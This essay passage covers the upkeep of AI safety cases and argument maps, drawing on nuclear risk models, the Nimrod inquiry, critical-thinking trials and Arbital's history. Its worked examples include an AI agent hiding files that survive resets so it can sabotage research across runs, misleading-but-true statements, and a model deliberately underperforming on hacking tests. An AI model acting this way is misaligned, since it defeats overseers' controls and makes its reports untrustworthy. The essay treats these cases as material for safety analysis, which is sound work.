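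Some dependencies run across the branches. Buhl and colleagues note that manipulated training would also undermine the result about simpler games, so D5.2 affects two parts of the argument. They also say that showing the agent has tried the highest-reward strategies helps much less if the reward itself is wrong, and whether the reward is right falls under key claim 2, in another branch. An engineer who changed something under key claim 2 and followed the arrows to the top would never pass through key claim 1, even though the evidence for key claim 1 had become stronger or weaker.

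### Tracing the effects of a change

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), Tim Kelly and John McDermid described how to update a safety case. Their method resembles truth maintenance, except that an engineer judges at each step whether the damage to the argument is real. For example, suppose the company in the AISI sketch discovers that its agent can hide files that survive the reset.

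1. **Identify the challenged item.** The discovery challenges a calculation under key claim 4. In made-up numbers, the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, at most 0.5% of them are bad, and successful sabotage needs 20 bad actions. One run should therefore contain about five bad actions at most, far too few. But if the agent can leave itself notes, its bad actions can add up, and four runs are enough to reach 20.
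2. **Trace the affected claims.** The calculation supports the claim that the agent can't take enough bad actions in a run. That claim supports another, that the agent can't sabotage research, which in turn supports key claim 4 and the conclusion that the system is safe. So far these are only *possibly* damaged, and the engineer has to check each one.
3. **Decide on a repair.** The company could use fresh hardware for every run, which would restore the original argument. It could redo the calculation for many runs together, or restrict the agent to questions where sabotage would do little harm. It might have to stop using the agent in the meantime.
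4. **Record it.** The entry should state what changed, which claims the engineer checked, and why the repair is enough. The repair needs checking too, since fresh hardware might bring faults of its own.

Tracing upwards from the calculation misses another argument that relies on the reset. Buhl and colleagues also use it to answer a different defeater, that the agent might sabotage research slowly through statements that are misleading but not false. If "developers reset the datacentre between runs" were a context box in GSN, the engineer would start there and check everything beneath it. The method finds only the dependencies that somebody has written down, so it works much better when facts used in several places have their own box.

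### Cases that check themselves

Kelly and McDermid's procedure begins when someone notices a problem. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system that would detect some of these problems. According to Lee and colleagues, the system links claims to live measurements and supports partly automated revision of the safety case, and Cârlan's team demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

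The proposal's two main parts are safety performance indicators and checkable safety arguments. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. For example, the claim that a model can't break into a certain kind of network might depend on the model succeeding in fewer than 5% of test attacks. If a new version succeeds in 8%, the claim loses its support and the software flags everything that depends on it. In a checkable safety argument, the links between claims are written precisely enough for software to test whether they still hold for the current system.

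Lee and colleagues built on this in a review of 112 studies. They list changes that can invalidate old evidence, including retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the software around a model. For each update, they suggest arguing that the developer followed a controlled procedure, that the new version is no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that all indicators remain within limits set in advance. Evidence should carry dates and links to earlier versions.

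The comparison with the previous version is the weakest part. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of tests, and each release raises that rate by a tenth. A test of ordinary size would not detect the rise from 1% to 1.1%, but after ten releases the rate would be about 2.6%. Fixed limits would catch this drift only if nobody loosened them.

Lee and colleagues' worked example has a similar problem. In it, an AI system based on GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, they report an inconsistency of 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the AI, and conclude that the new process is no worse. They set the acceptable difference at 5%. If that means five percentage points, inconsistency could have risen to nearly 8% and still passed. When they apply the threshold, they compare it with the 2.8% inconsistency rather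 than the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 points. The system passes under either rule, but a reviewer would need to know which one applies before checking the next version.

The next version of a model might arrive without warning, because organisations often use models that another company updates. Lee and colleagues propose software for building and validating safety cases, and a registry that would preserve approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. These tools are designs, and someone would still have to match each test result to the right version of the model.

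### What OpenAI proposed

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed safety cases for an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

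Several of the guidelines concern upkeep and honesty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists recorded dissents, audits, a statement of the remaining risks, and investigations after incidents. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes tamper-proof storage for records of agents' actions, which would protect the provenance of the evidence. It also notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

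Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would be a big improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on lists of risks, and wanted foiled or abandoned attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents. Including those attempts would matter for an indicator, because a count of successful escapes could stay at zero while attempts became more common.

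By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that four outside organisations had also agreed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, work the company said would complement "our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. These claims would fit easily into a CAE diagram. But Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence.

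No developer seems to have published a safety case along with its revision history, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone is maintaining one. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes two related practices, Anthropic's recurring Risk Reports and a Google DeepMind process that includes safety cases. Anthropic also records changes to its safety policy, but the argument that a model is safe can fail without any change to the policy.

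OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under Californian and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

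### How nuclear plants keep their models current

Nuclear engineers have much longer experience of keeping risk arguments current. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant could suffer an accident such as damage to the reactor core. It uses event trees to map what might happen after an initial fault, and fault trees to trace a failure back to its possible causes.

In a simplified fault tree, cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the power supply fails. Engineers list the smallest sets of failures that would stop cooling, here {pump 1, pump 2} and {power}. De Kleer's labels use the same idea for assumptions. If each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power with probability 0.001, and all failures are independent, the estimated chance of losing cooling is about 0.01² + 0.001 = 0.0011. If 5% of pump failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the estimate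 rises to about 0.0016. If engineers then find from maintenance records that the pumps fail three times as often as they assumed, it rises further to about 0.0033.

The model therefore has to match the plant as built and as operated, which may differ from the original drawings. The table shows common reasons for an update, with rough equivalents for AI:

| At a nuclear plant | For an AI system |
|---|---|
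| Engineers replace or rearrange equipment | The developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |
| Operators change a procedure | The company changes how people monitor the model |
| Equipment fails more often than expected | Incidents or failed tests exceed a threshold |
| A similar plant reports a new kind of fault | Another developer discloses a new kind of misbehaviour |
| A scheduled review falls due | The same |

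US rules require operators of reactors with the newer "combined licence" to upgrade their risk model every four years until the plant closes permanently, and each new version must meet recent technical standards. Operators of other reactors can choose to use a risk model to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment. Those who do must review changes to the plant, its operation and relevant experience at least once every two refuelling outages. The industry's standard distinguishes routine maintenance of a model from upgrades, such as adopting a new method, and requires peer review for upgrades.

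This takes permanent specialist staff to compare the model with drawings, procedures and failure records. It also works partly because pumps fail often enough for staff to count the failures. Nobody has comparable records for C2, the claim about unintended goals, and an AI system, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, report that researchers have applied fault and event trees to an AI takeover, but suspect that the trees are too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic, political and social interactions as well as failed components.

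An up-to-date model can also leave out the event that causes an accident, and more accurate data on parts such as pumps won't fix that omission. The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and it knocked out most of the backup power.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

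In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the best chance to find the design flaws that caused the crash. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

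That assumption made the argument circular. If engineers rate a hazard as unlikely because they already believe the aircraft is safe, the rating can't count as evidence of safety. Doyle's truth maintenance system would reject such circular support, but only if somebody had entered the assumption, and on paper the rating would have looked like an independent engineering judgment.

A legal duty to maintain a safety case ensures that somebody has the job, a deadline and usually a budget, which people who update argument maps voluntarily often lack. But it doesn't make that person look hard for reasons not to proceed. The organisation that writes the case usually also wants permission to proceed, and a reviewer who depends on that organisation may not push hard on objections. OpenAI's proposed vetoes and recorded dissents could help, particularly if outsiders can see how often managers use them.

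Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and involving the people who operate the equipment more closely in writing them. He wanted the writers to start by asking what could go wrong. The blank evidence box in the AISI sketch is a small example of this attitude, though Buhl and colleagues were not seeking approval for a product.

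## What trials show about mapping and the quality of reasoning

The Nimrod safety case set out a formal argument but left its main assumption unquestioned, so producing a structured argument doesn't guarantee careful thought. Researchers have tested whether it helps people reason better, mostly in university critical thinking courses and sometimes with intelligence analysts.

Most of these studies report an effect size, which is a difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An improvement of 0.7 would move an average student past about 76% of the class's original scores.

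### Courses built around mapping

van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, describes a course that he and his colleagues developed at the University of Melbourne from the late 1990s. Students spent the semester mapping arguments with software written for the purpose. They took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and again at the end, and the better result counted for 5% of their grade, which gave them a reason to try both times. Scores rose by about 20%, an effect of 0.87, but there was no comparison group.

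Philosophers at Monash University were sceptical and agreed to compare their students' gains with Melbourne's. The Monash students began slightly ahead and improved far less. Charles Twardy, one of the sceptics, suspected a founder effect, in which a method works because its inventor teaches it with unusual enthusiasm, so he took over the lectures himself for a class of about 135. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy reports a gain of 0.72, compared with an average of about 0.8 under van Gelder, even though he thought he had taught the first half badly. The course evidently didn't need its inventor as lecturer, but Twardy used van Gelder's software and materials, and van Gelder still taught two of the nine tutorial groups.

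The most common mistake in Twardy's class was to draw premises that only work together as if they were separate reasons. To find missing premises, his students learned the rule that every meaningful term in a conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. In the running example, K contains the phrases "at scale" and "against its operators' wishes", neither of which appears in C1, C2 or C3. A mapmaker applying the rule would therefore have looked for the warrant W. Students knew the rule by heart but often failed to apply it for the first half of the semester.

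Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, pooled 119 findings from 52 studies of university students. She converted each finding into a gain over one semester:

| Type of course | Findings | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, no critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Other subjects, some critical thinking | 27 | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
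| Philosophy, no critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy, no mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking outside philosophy | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy, with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| The 7 of those 10 with the most mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

Courses with mapping did about twice as well as similar courses without it. This isn't independent confirmation of the Melbourne results, because Van Gelder suggested the project and supervised the thesis, and his team had already collected much of the data.

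van Gelder's own later pool of 26 before-and-after studies gives an effect of about 0.7, or 0.85 for the 15 studies with the most intensive mapping. Many of the 26 are unpublished. Including them guards against the tendency of journals to favour positive results, but it also makes the figure harder to check. It appears to be the most recent pooled estimate for mapping itself. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument visualization, says that the evidence still needs consolidating.

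### Separating the map from the teaching

Students on a mapping course also do more exercises, get more feedback and spend the semester on roughly the skill the test measures. A forum post about the thesis, *to learn critical thinking study critical thinking*, described it as unsurprising that such a course improved critical thinking more than an ethics course did.

Teaching methods can have large effects without maps. Twardy cites a survey of 62 introductory physics courses in which interactive teaching produced gains of 2.18, compared with 0.88 for traditional teaching. In Álvarez Ortiz's data, students in one ordinary philosophy course gained 0.42, more than the average for critical thinking courses without mapping. The philosophy course used the Keller Plan, under which students work at their own pace and must master each unit before starting the next.

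Studies without a comparison group also tend to report larger effects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of critical thinking teaching in general. The average effect was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after, 0.33 in comparisons without random assignment and 0.30 in randomised experiments. Reducing van Gelder's 0.7 in the same proportion as the drop from 0.39 to 0.30 gives about 0.54, and reducing it by the same amount gives 0.61. This rough adjustment suggests that weak study designs don't explain the whole effect.

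Adding a comparison group doesn't help much if the groups also have different teachers. *Using Argument Diagrams to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which one lecturer's students learned with diagrams and other lecturers' students learned by traditional methods, so any difference could be due to the lecturer. Some later studies have no comparison group. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli tested one group of Italian university students three times over four days.

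*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The researchers compared them with 56 other first-year students, focusing recruitment on those who had wanted a place in the seminar but couldn't get one. Students weren't randomly assigned to the groups. Both groups took two versions of the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, 85 days apart.

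The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The effect size was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. But the seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and students with low scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also marked essays on the same readings. The 15 essays from seminar students were better than 44 from a large lecture course, with an effect size of 0.87. The seminar essays were better structured and showed a better understanding of the arguments. This suggests that the students had learned something they could use outside the test, but the evidence comes from one grader and one seminar class.

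The measured improvement also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues mention other research in which students took both the LSAT questions and the California test, and the effects on the LSAT were only a third as large. Many of the earlier mapping studies used the California test, so their results may exaggerate the improvement in reasoning. Eva van der Brugge, who worked on the Princeton study, concludes in her thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018), that purpose-built critical thinking tests mostly fail to meet accepted standards of measurement.

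The Princeton study still doesn't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the intensive teaching. Three instructors helped 15 students at a time, every student got written feedback each week, and the problem sets took about five and a half hours a week. The comparison group had no training in argument analysis. A seminar that taught the same skills in prose, with the same staff and hours, might have worked just as well. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe laboratory experiments that would test it by having one group learn from diagrams and another from matching descriptions in words.

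### What happens when people only read a map

Most people who consult a map of AI risk won't have taken a course in mapping. The psychologists Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart have studied what people gain just from reading an argument map. In a 2010 experiment with 400 psychology students, those who read an argument as a map remembered more of it than those who read it as text, but didn't understand it any better. In experiments published in 2013, reading and building maps again improved immediate recall.

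In 2012 they also reported on a test of an eight-week online course that taught critical thinking through mapping. Of the 74 students in the study, those who took the course improved more than a group that had no teaching, both overall and in analysing arguments. As at Princeton, the improvement could come from the teaching or from the maps.

Reading a map can also make people overlook what isn't on it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw a version without several of the main branches should have given much more probability to "all other problems", but they raised it far too little, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. If a map of the argument for K leaves out M, the claim that developers will knowingly deploy systems with unintended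 goals, readers may similarly underestimate the chance that K comes about in a way the map doesn't show.

### Grids for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have long taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. An analyst draws a grid with rival explanations along the top and evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method should help when analysts have rival explanations for the same facts.

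In its simplest form, though, the method counts weak and strong evidence equally. Suppose an AI model fails a hacking test, either because it lacks the skill or because it is holding back. Two pieces of evidence are each 1.5 times as likely if it is holding back, and a third is 50 times as likely if it lacks the skill. The method counts two pieces against lack of skill and one against holding back, so it favours holding back. But if the three pieces are independent, together they favour lack of skill by about 22 to 1 (50 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5).

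In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts who had trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it made analysts less likely to favour what they already believed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

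In 2020, Christopher Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with a method that takes people through Bayes's theorem in stages. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with pieces of evidence that depended on each other. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses also made people's probabilities less coherent.

Correcting people's probabilities afterwards did improve accuracy. In a 2018 study of analysts, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each person's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across people. Together, these two steps reduced the average error by 61%. Paleka and colleagues found that making a language model's forecasts consistent didn't reliably improve them, so the averaging probably accounted for much of the reduction. A registry could keep everyone's original numbers and show a corrected average beside them.

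### Building networks or writing together

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that US intelligence analysts typically work alone and without special tools. The US government's CREATE programme paid four academic teams to develop software to help people reason together.

One of the systems, BARD, helps people with no background in the subject build a Bayesian network as a group (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020). Each member first works alone, usually under a pseudonym, and can see the others' work only after sharing their own. A facilitator then combines their contributions into one network. The software calculates the probabilities and helps the group write a report.

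One of the training problems concerns Sam, a swimmer accused of doping. About 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test is positive for 95% of cheats and 2% of honest athletes. A positive test raises the probability that Sam cheated from 1% to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that Sam was taking a medicine known to trigger positive results, and the probability falls to 49%. People find this last step difficult because the new evidence bears on whether Sam cheated only indirectly, by providing another explanation for the positive tests.

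Nicholson and colleagues summarise two trials:

| | People working alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| BARD users | 29 | 198 started, 145 finished |
| Comparison | 30 people with general training in reasoning and office software | 44 individuals with pen-and-paper probability methods started, 23 finished |
| Task | Three short probability problems | Three problems over five weeks |
| Measure | Marks for reports from raters who didn't know which method people had used | Marks from outside raters |
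| Result | Substantially better with BARD | Significantly better with BARD on all three problems |

The trial with people working alone is better evidence for the value of the networks. The other trial compared groups with individuals, so teamwork might explain the result, and nearly half of the comparison group dropped out. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge the problem with teamwork and say they couldn't afford to add groups without BARD.

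The marking may also have favoured BARD. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, the full report on the trial with people working alone, explains that some marks were for background, such as whether sources were reliable and independent. BARD's report template is designed to draw out such points. All the problems also suited Bayesian networks. The researchers could write a marking scheme because they knew the right answers, but nobody could write one for C2, the claim about unintended goals.

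Van Gelder helped lead the University of Melbourne project that built SWARM, another CREATE system. SWARM gives users much more freedom, letting members of a group write reports in ordinary prose, comment on and rate one another's drafts, and improve the best ones together. In 2020 the team reported that groups using SWARM wrote better-reasoned reports than analysts who worked alone with their usual methods.

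These results don't show which system is better, because the teams used different problems and participants. Testing whether building a network adds anything to discussion and writing would require giving the same problems to groups using BARD and groups using SWARM.

### Better scores, better forecasts and changed minds

These trials measured different things, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. After a mapping course, Ana might see at once that C1, C2 and C3 support K only together. She could still give K a probability that is inconsistent with her probabilities for the premises, and even consistent probabilities can be wrong. Even if her forecasts were accurate today, she might be slow to change them when new evidence arrived.

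In the 2018 study, analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were better than the others at one of these abilities, judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at another, estimating probabilities accurately. The classroom trials measured neither the coherence of people's probabilities nor the accuracy of their forecasts. The trials with analysts measured accuracy, but on artificial problems with known answers, and solving those is easier than forecasting real events.

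For a registry that tracks arguments over time, the most important question is whether people change their minds when they should. BARD's group trial came closest to testing this. Two of its three problems had a second stage, in which participants had to revise their analysis in light of new information. The BARD groups did better on both problems, but Nicholson and colleagues report results only for each problem as a whole, not for the revisions. The classroom studies didn't test revision. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk recorded how forecasts changed over eight weeks, but it had no comparison group that argued without the same structure.

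A small test of software that weighs arguments about biological data suggests that experts may resist changing their minds. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* reports that 56% of the biologists used their own knowledge to override the system's results, while most of the non-biologists understood the results and reached the conclusion the system supported. The biologists also rejected changes that the researchers had made to the weight the system gave particular evidence. They may have been right, since the changes were arbitrary. A good measure of revision therefore has to compare people's changes of mind with what the evidence warrants, not just count them.

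### A trial for a map of AI risk

None of the trials described here used a map of AI risk arguments. A trial that did could use the running example:

1. Recruit people who know something about machine learning but haven't studied AI risk. Randomly give each person the argument for K as a map, as a numbered list that states the same claims and links in words, or as an ordinary essay. Everyone gets the same amount of time, practice and feedback.
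2. Ask for probabilities for K and each premise. Also ask how these would change if a large study found that test results do carry over to real use.
3. Two weeks later, show half of each group a real study with that finding, and show the other half something irrelevant. Then ask for all the probabilities again.
4. Have people who don't know which version each participant read mark a short written explanation of any changes.

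If the map readers did better than the people with the numbered list, the diagram would be the likely reason. If both groups did better than the essay readers, the benefit would come from separating and linking the claims, which a registry could do without a diagram.

The study in step 3 counts against R, so it should lower C3 and K but barely change C1 and C2. Suppose Ana starts with 0.16 for K and says such a study would lower it to 0.08. If she later gives 0.15, she has barely responded to evidence she had called important, and if she gives 0.02, she has responded more than she said she would. The answers from people who saw something irrelevant would show how much answers change without relevant evidence.

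Keeping to a stated plan shows only consistency, so the trial would also need forecasts that resolve within about a year, such as forecasts of METR's next measurements, to test accuracy. To check for the mistake people made with the car fault tree, researchers could leave M off some of the maps and ask every participant how likely K is to come about in a way their map doesn't show.

The trial would have to be fairly large. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d needs about 16/d² people in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the Princeton seminar would take about 32 people per group, but that seminar lasted 12 weeks, and an hour with a map would probably have a much smaller effect. An effect of 0.3 would take about 180 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 would take 400.

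## Who does the upkeep, and why maps go stale

A trial of an argument map can finish in a few weeks, but a map that tracks a debate needs someone to maintain it for years. Finding that person has often been harder than building the map. Arbital, the website where readers could attach probabilities to claims about AI alignment, is an unusually well-documented example because its founder published two accounts of what went wrong.

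### Arbital's three years

Yudkowsky suggested the idea to the programmer Alexei Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev writes in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that he looked up earlier attempts to map knowledge and found "a huge graveyard", with no successes as far as he could tell. He turned the idea down, then changed his mind in January 2015.

In a 55-page document, Yudkowsky described the plan to solve five problems, roughly in order: explaining concepts, hosting debates, notifying people of changes that concerned them, rating pages and rating users. The main topic was AI safety, but the team feared that a site on that subject written mostly by Yudkowsky would never gain wide acceptance, so in 2016 it concentrated on explaining mathematics instead.

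At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week, and between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom came from an older guide by Yudkowsky. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors. People kept telling Andreev they wanted such a site. It took him some time to realise that they wanted to read explanations, but almost nobody would write them. In an earlier status report, *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), he estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. The team considered paying writers but decided this wouldn't work on a large scale.

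The team then turned to debate. Each claim got its own page, where readers could give it a probability or say how much they agreed with it, and bloggers could reuse the claim in later posts. Andreev and a co-author argued in *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016) that the site could bring together conversations that had scattered as LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, declined. The team had ruled out trees of arguments, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals almost from the start because they are hard to read and laborious to create and maintain.

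Andreev thought the claims were "moderately successful", though he gave no figures. Voting on a claim takes seconds, but someone first has to write it and link it to a post. He suspected that most people with 15 free minutes would rather spend them on Facebook.

He burned out at the beginning of 2017 and came back convinced that few people would put serious effort into improving online debate. His two colleagues wanted to continue as planned, and they left. He worked on a blogging platform for the rest of the year, burned out again, and began closing the company.

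### What the commenters thought

Several readers of the two posts blamed the website more than the writers. They had thought they needed an invitation, and one had tried to open an account and failed. *Arbital's next pillar*, which announced the debating features, invited people to vote on claims and propose comments, but by default a comment appeared only if the page's owner approved it. Pages could take 30 seconds to load. One commenter described Arbital as an invitation-only site that nobody had promoted and that then failed for lack of contributors.

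Andreev accepted that the team had probably been too closed. But he pointed out that it had approached people who were excited about the site and already blogged a lot, so he expected even less from everyone else. Both explanations could be right, since being too closed would explain why strangers didn't contribute, but not why people with invitations wrote so little.

One of those invited made only a few small edits and explained why in a comment. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, he could help a particular person, tailor an explanation to them and get thanked within hours. On Arbital he would have had to pick the topic, imagine the readers and fit his page between other people's pages, which he hadn't checked. Relying on other people's work is also a worry in a claim registry. If Tom rests a claim on one of Ana's, the strength of his argument depends on her wording, which she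 may change.

Wikipedia shows that people will maintain a large shared text without pay. An early administrator of the Czech edition commented that it depends on a committed community that offers feedback, status, responsibilities and some real power, not on random visitors who click "edit". Yudkowsky's design for Arbital included incentives for writers, but the project ran out of time before anyone built them. Arbital's failure is therefore good evidence that enthusiasm for a map doesn't turn into work on it, but weaker evidence about what well-designed rewards could achieve.

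### Where the pages went

By the 2020s people could no longer log in to Arbital, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 the LessWrong team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky works, to move the public content to its own site. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words of that content.

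The claims feature also came back, since LessWrong once had a nearly identical tool for predictions. But the guides, prerequisites and relationships between pages arrived in a limited, read-only form. This is a poor fit for an argument map, because editors can rewrite a page so that it no longer relies on another but can't update the relationship displayed between them.

Some of the terminology has also changed. The announcement recommends a page on the "context disaster", in which an AI system behaves well in training but badly once it is more capable and in use. It notes that people now call this "misgeneralization". Someone who searched a registry for the newer term could miss the older claim and enter it again.

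### Recording why engineers chose a design

Software engineers had the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they began recording the reasons for their designs as issues, positions and arguments. *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (Conklin and Yakemovic, 1991) describes a field trial at the computer company NCR. A development team kept its notes as indented text, and somebody later transferred them to the graphical program gIBIS. The transfer revealed 11 design errors, and the estimated savings were three to six times the cost of keeping the notes.

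This is one of the few favourable published estimates, but it comes from a single project with no comparison team, and Conklin had helped to create gIBIS. A careful review of ordinary minutes might have caught some of the same errors. The trial does suggest that people will tolerate the work when they benefit from it themselves before the project ends, as the team that wrote these notes did.

The work is demanding. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes four tasks that beginners have to manage at once while also thinking about the design: separating ideas that somebody has run together, deciding what type each one is, giving it a short name, and linking it to the rest. Turning the sentence about AI agents into C1, C2, C3 and K involves all four.

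Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall took a broader view in *Formality Considered Harmful*. They had built and studied several systems that asked users to make structure, content or procedures explicit, and found that users often couldn't or wouldn't. Their reasons apply closely to argument maps:

- **Effort.** Choosing a type and a link for each thought interrupts the thinking.
- **Tacit knowledge.** An engineer who has tested many AI systems may distrust a result without being able to state the premise behind her distrust.
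- **Premature structure.** People have to commit themselves to categories before they understand the problem, and later find those categories awkward to change.
- **Different situations.** A structure that suits one person or task may not suit another. A policy adviser and an AI researcher would probably divide up C3 differently.

Shipman and Marshall recommended letting people start with ordinary text and add structure gradually, as they find a use for it. In a registry, Ana could attach a paragraph of doubts to C3 and turn one of them into a claim only when somebody wanted to dispute it. This saves effort at the start, but the software can't pass a change on to a doubt that is still only text in a paragraph.

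People also don't always put their effort where it matters. *Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Stumpf 1997) cites an early report by Conklin and Michael Begeman that gIBIS users often discussed and structured uncontroversial items more than the important, disputed ones. A large map can therefore be detailed and up to date mainly on points that didn't need the work.

### Living reviews and risk registers

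Medical researchers face a similar problem with systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. In 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 of them to see how soon new evidence called for an update. Such evidence had appeared within two years of publication for 23% of the reviews, within one year for 15%, and by the time of publication for 7%.

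Researchers who publish a *living* systematic review promise to keep searching for new studies, often every month, and to add them as they appear. Dozens of these reviews began during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many never had a second version. The share depends on when somebody counts, because a review that began last month has had no time to lapse. Authors don't always announce that they have stopped, so if the last search is two years old, a reader may not know whether nothing new has appeared or nobody has looked.

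Guidance for living reviews suggests reserving them for questions that matter to a decision, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer. C1, the claim about AI systems that can act alone for weeks, meets all three conditions. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. It probably fails the third condition because few experiments bear on it, so a registry could go years without reviewing it.

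A corporate risk register comes closer to a claim registry in form. It lists things that could go wrong, usually with scores for likelihood and impact, an owner and a planned response. Companies pay staff to fill it in, so it shouldn't have Arbital's shortage of writers. But Elmar Kutsch and colleagues reported in 2013 that managers of IT projects often disengaged from the official risk procedures, for example because they doubted the procedures were worthwhile. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in 2009 that much corporate risk management had become a way of producing records for auditors. Such research relies heavily on interviews, case studies and argument, so it doesn't show what share of register entries go unused.

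Readers can at least see when a living review is out of date. A risk register can be stale even when every entry has a recent date, if the people who entered the dates only confirmed that the entries existed. The Nimrod safety case had much the same weakness.

### Four causes of decay

Maps go stale for at least four reasons, and curing one may do nothing for the others.

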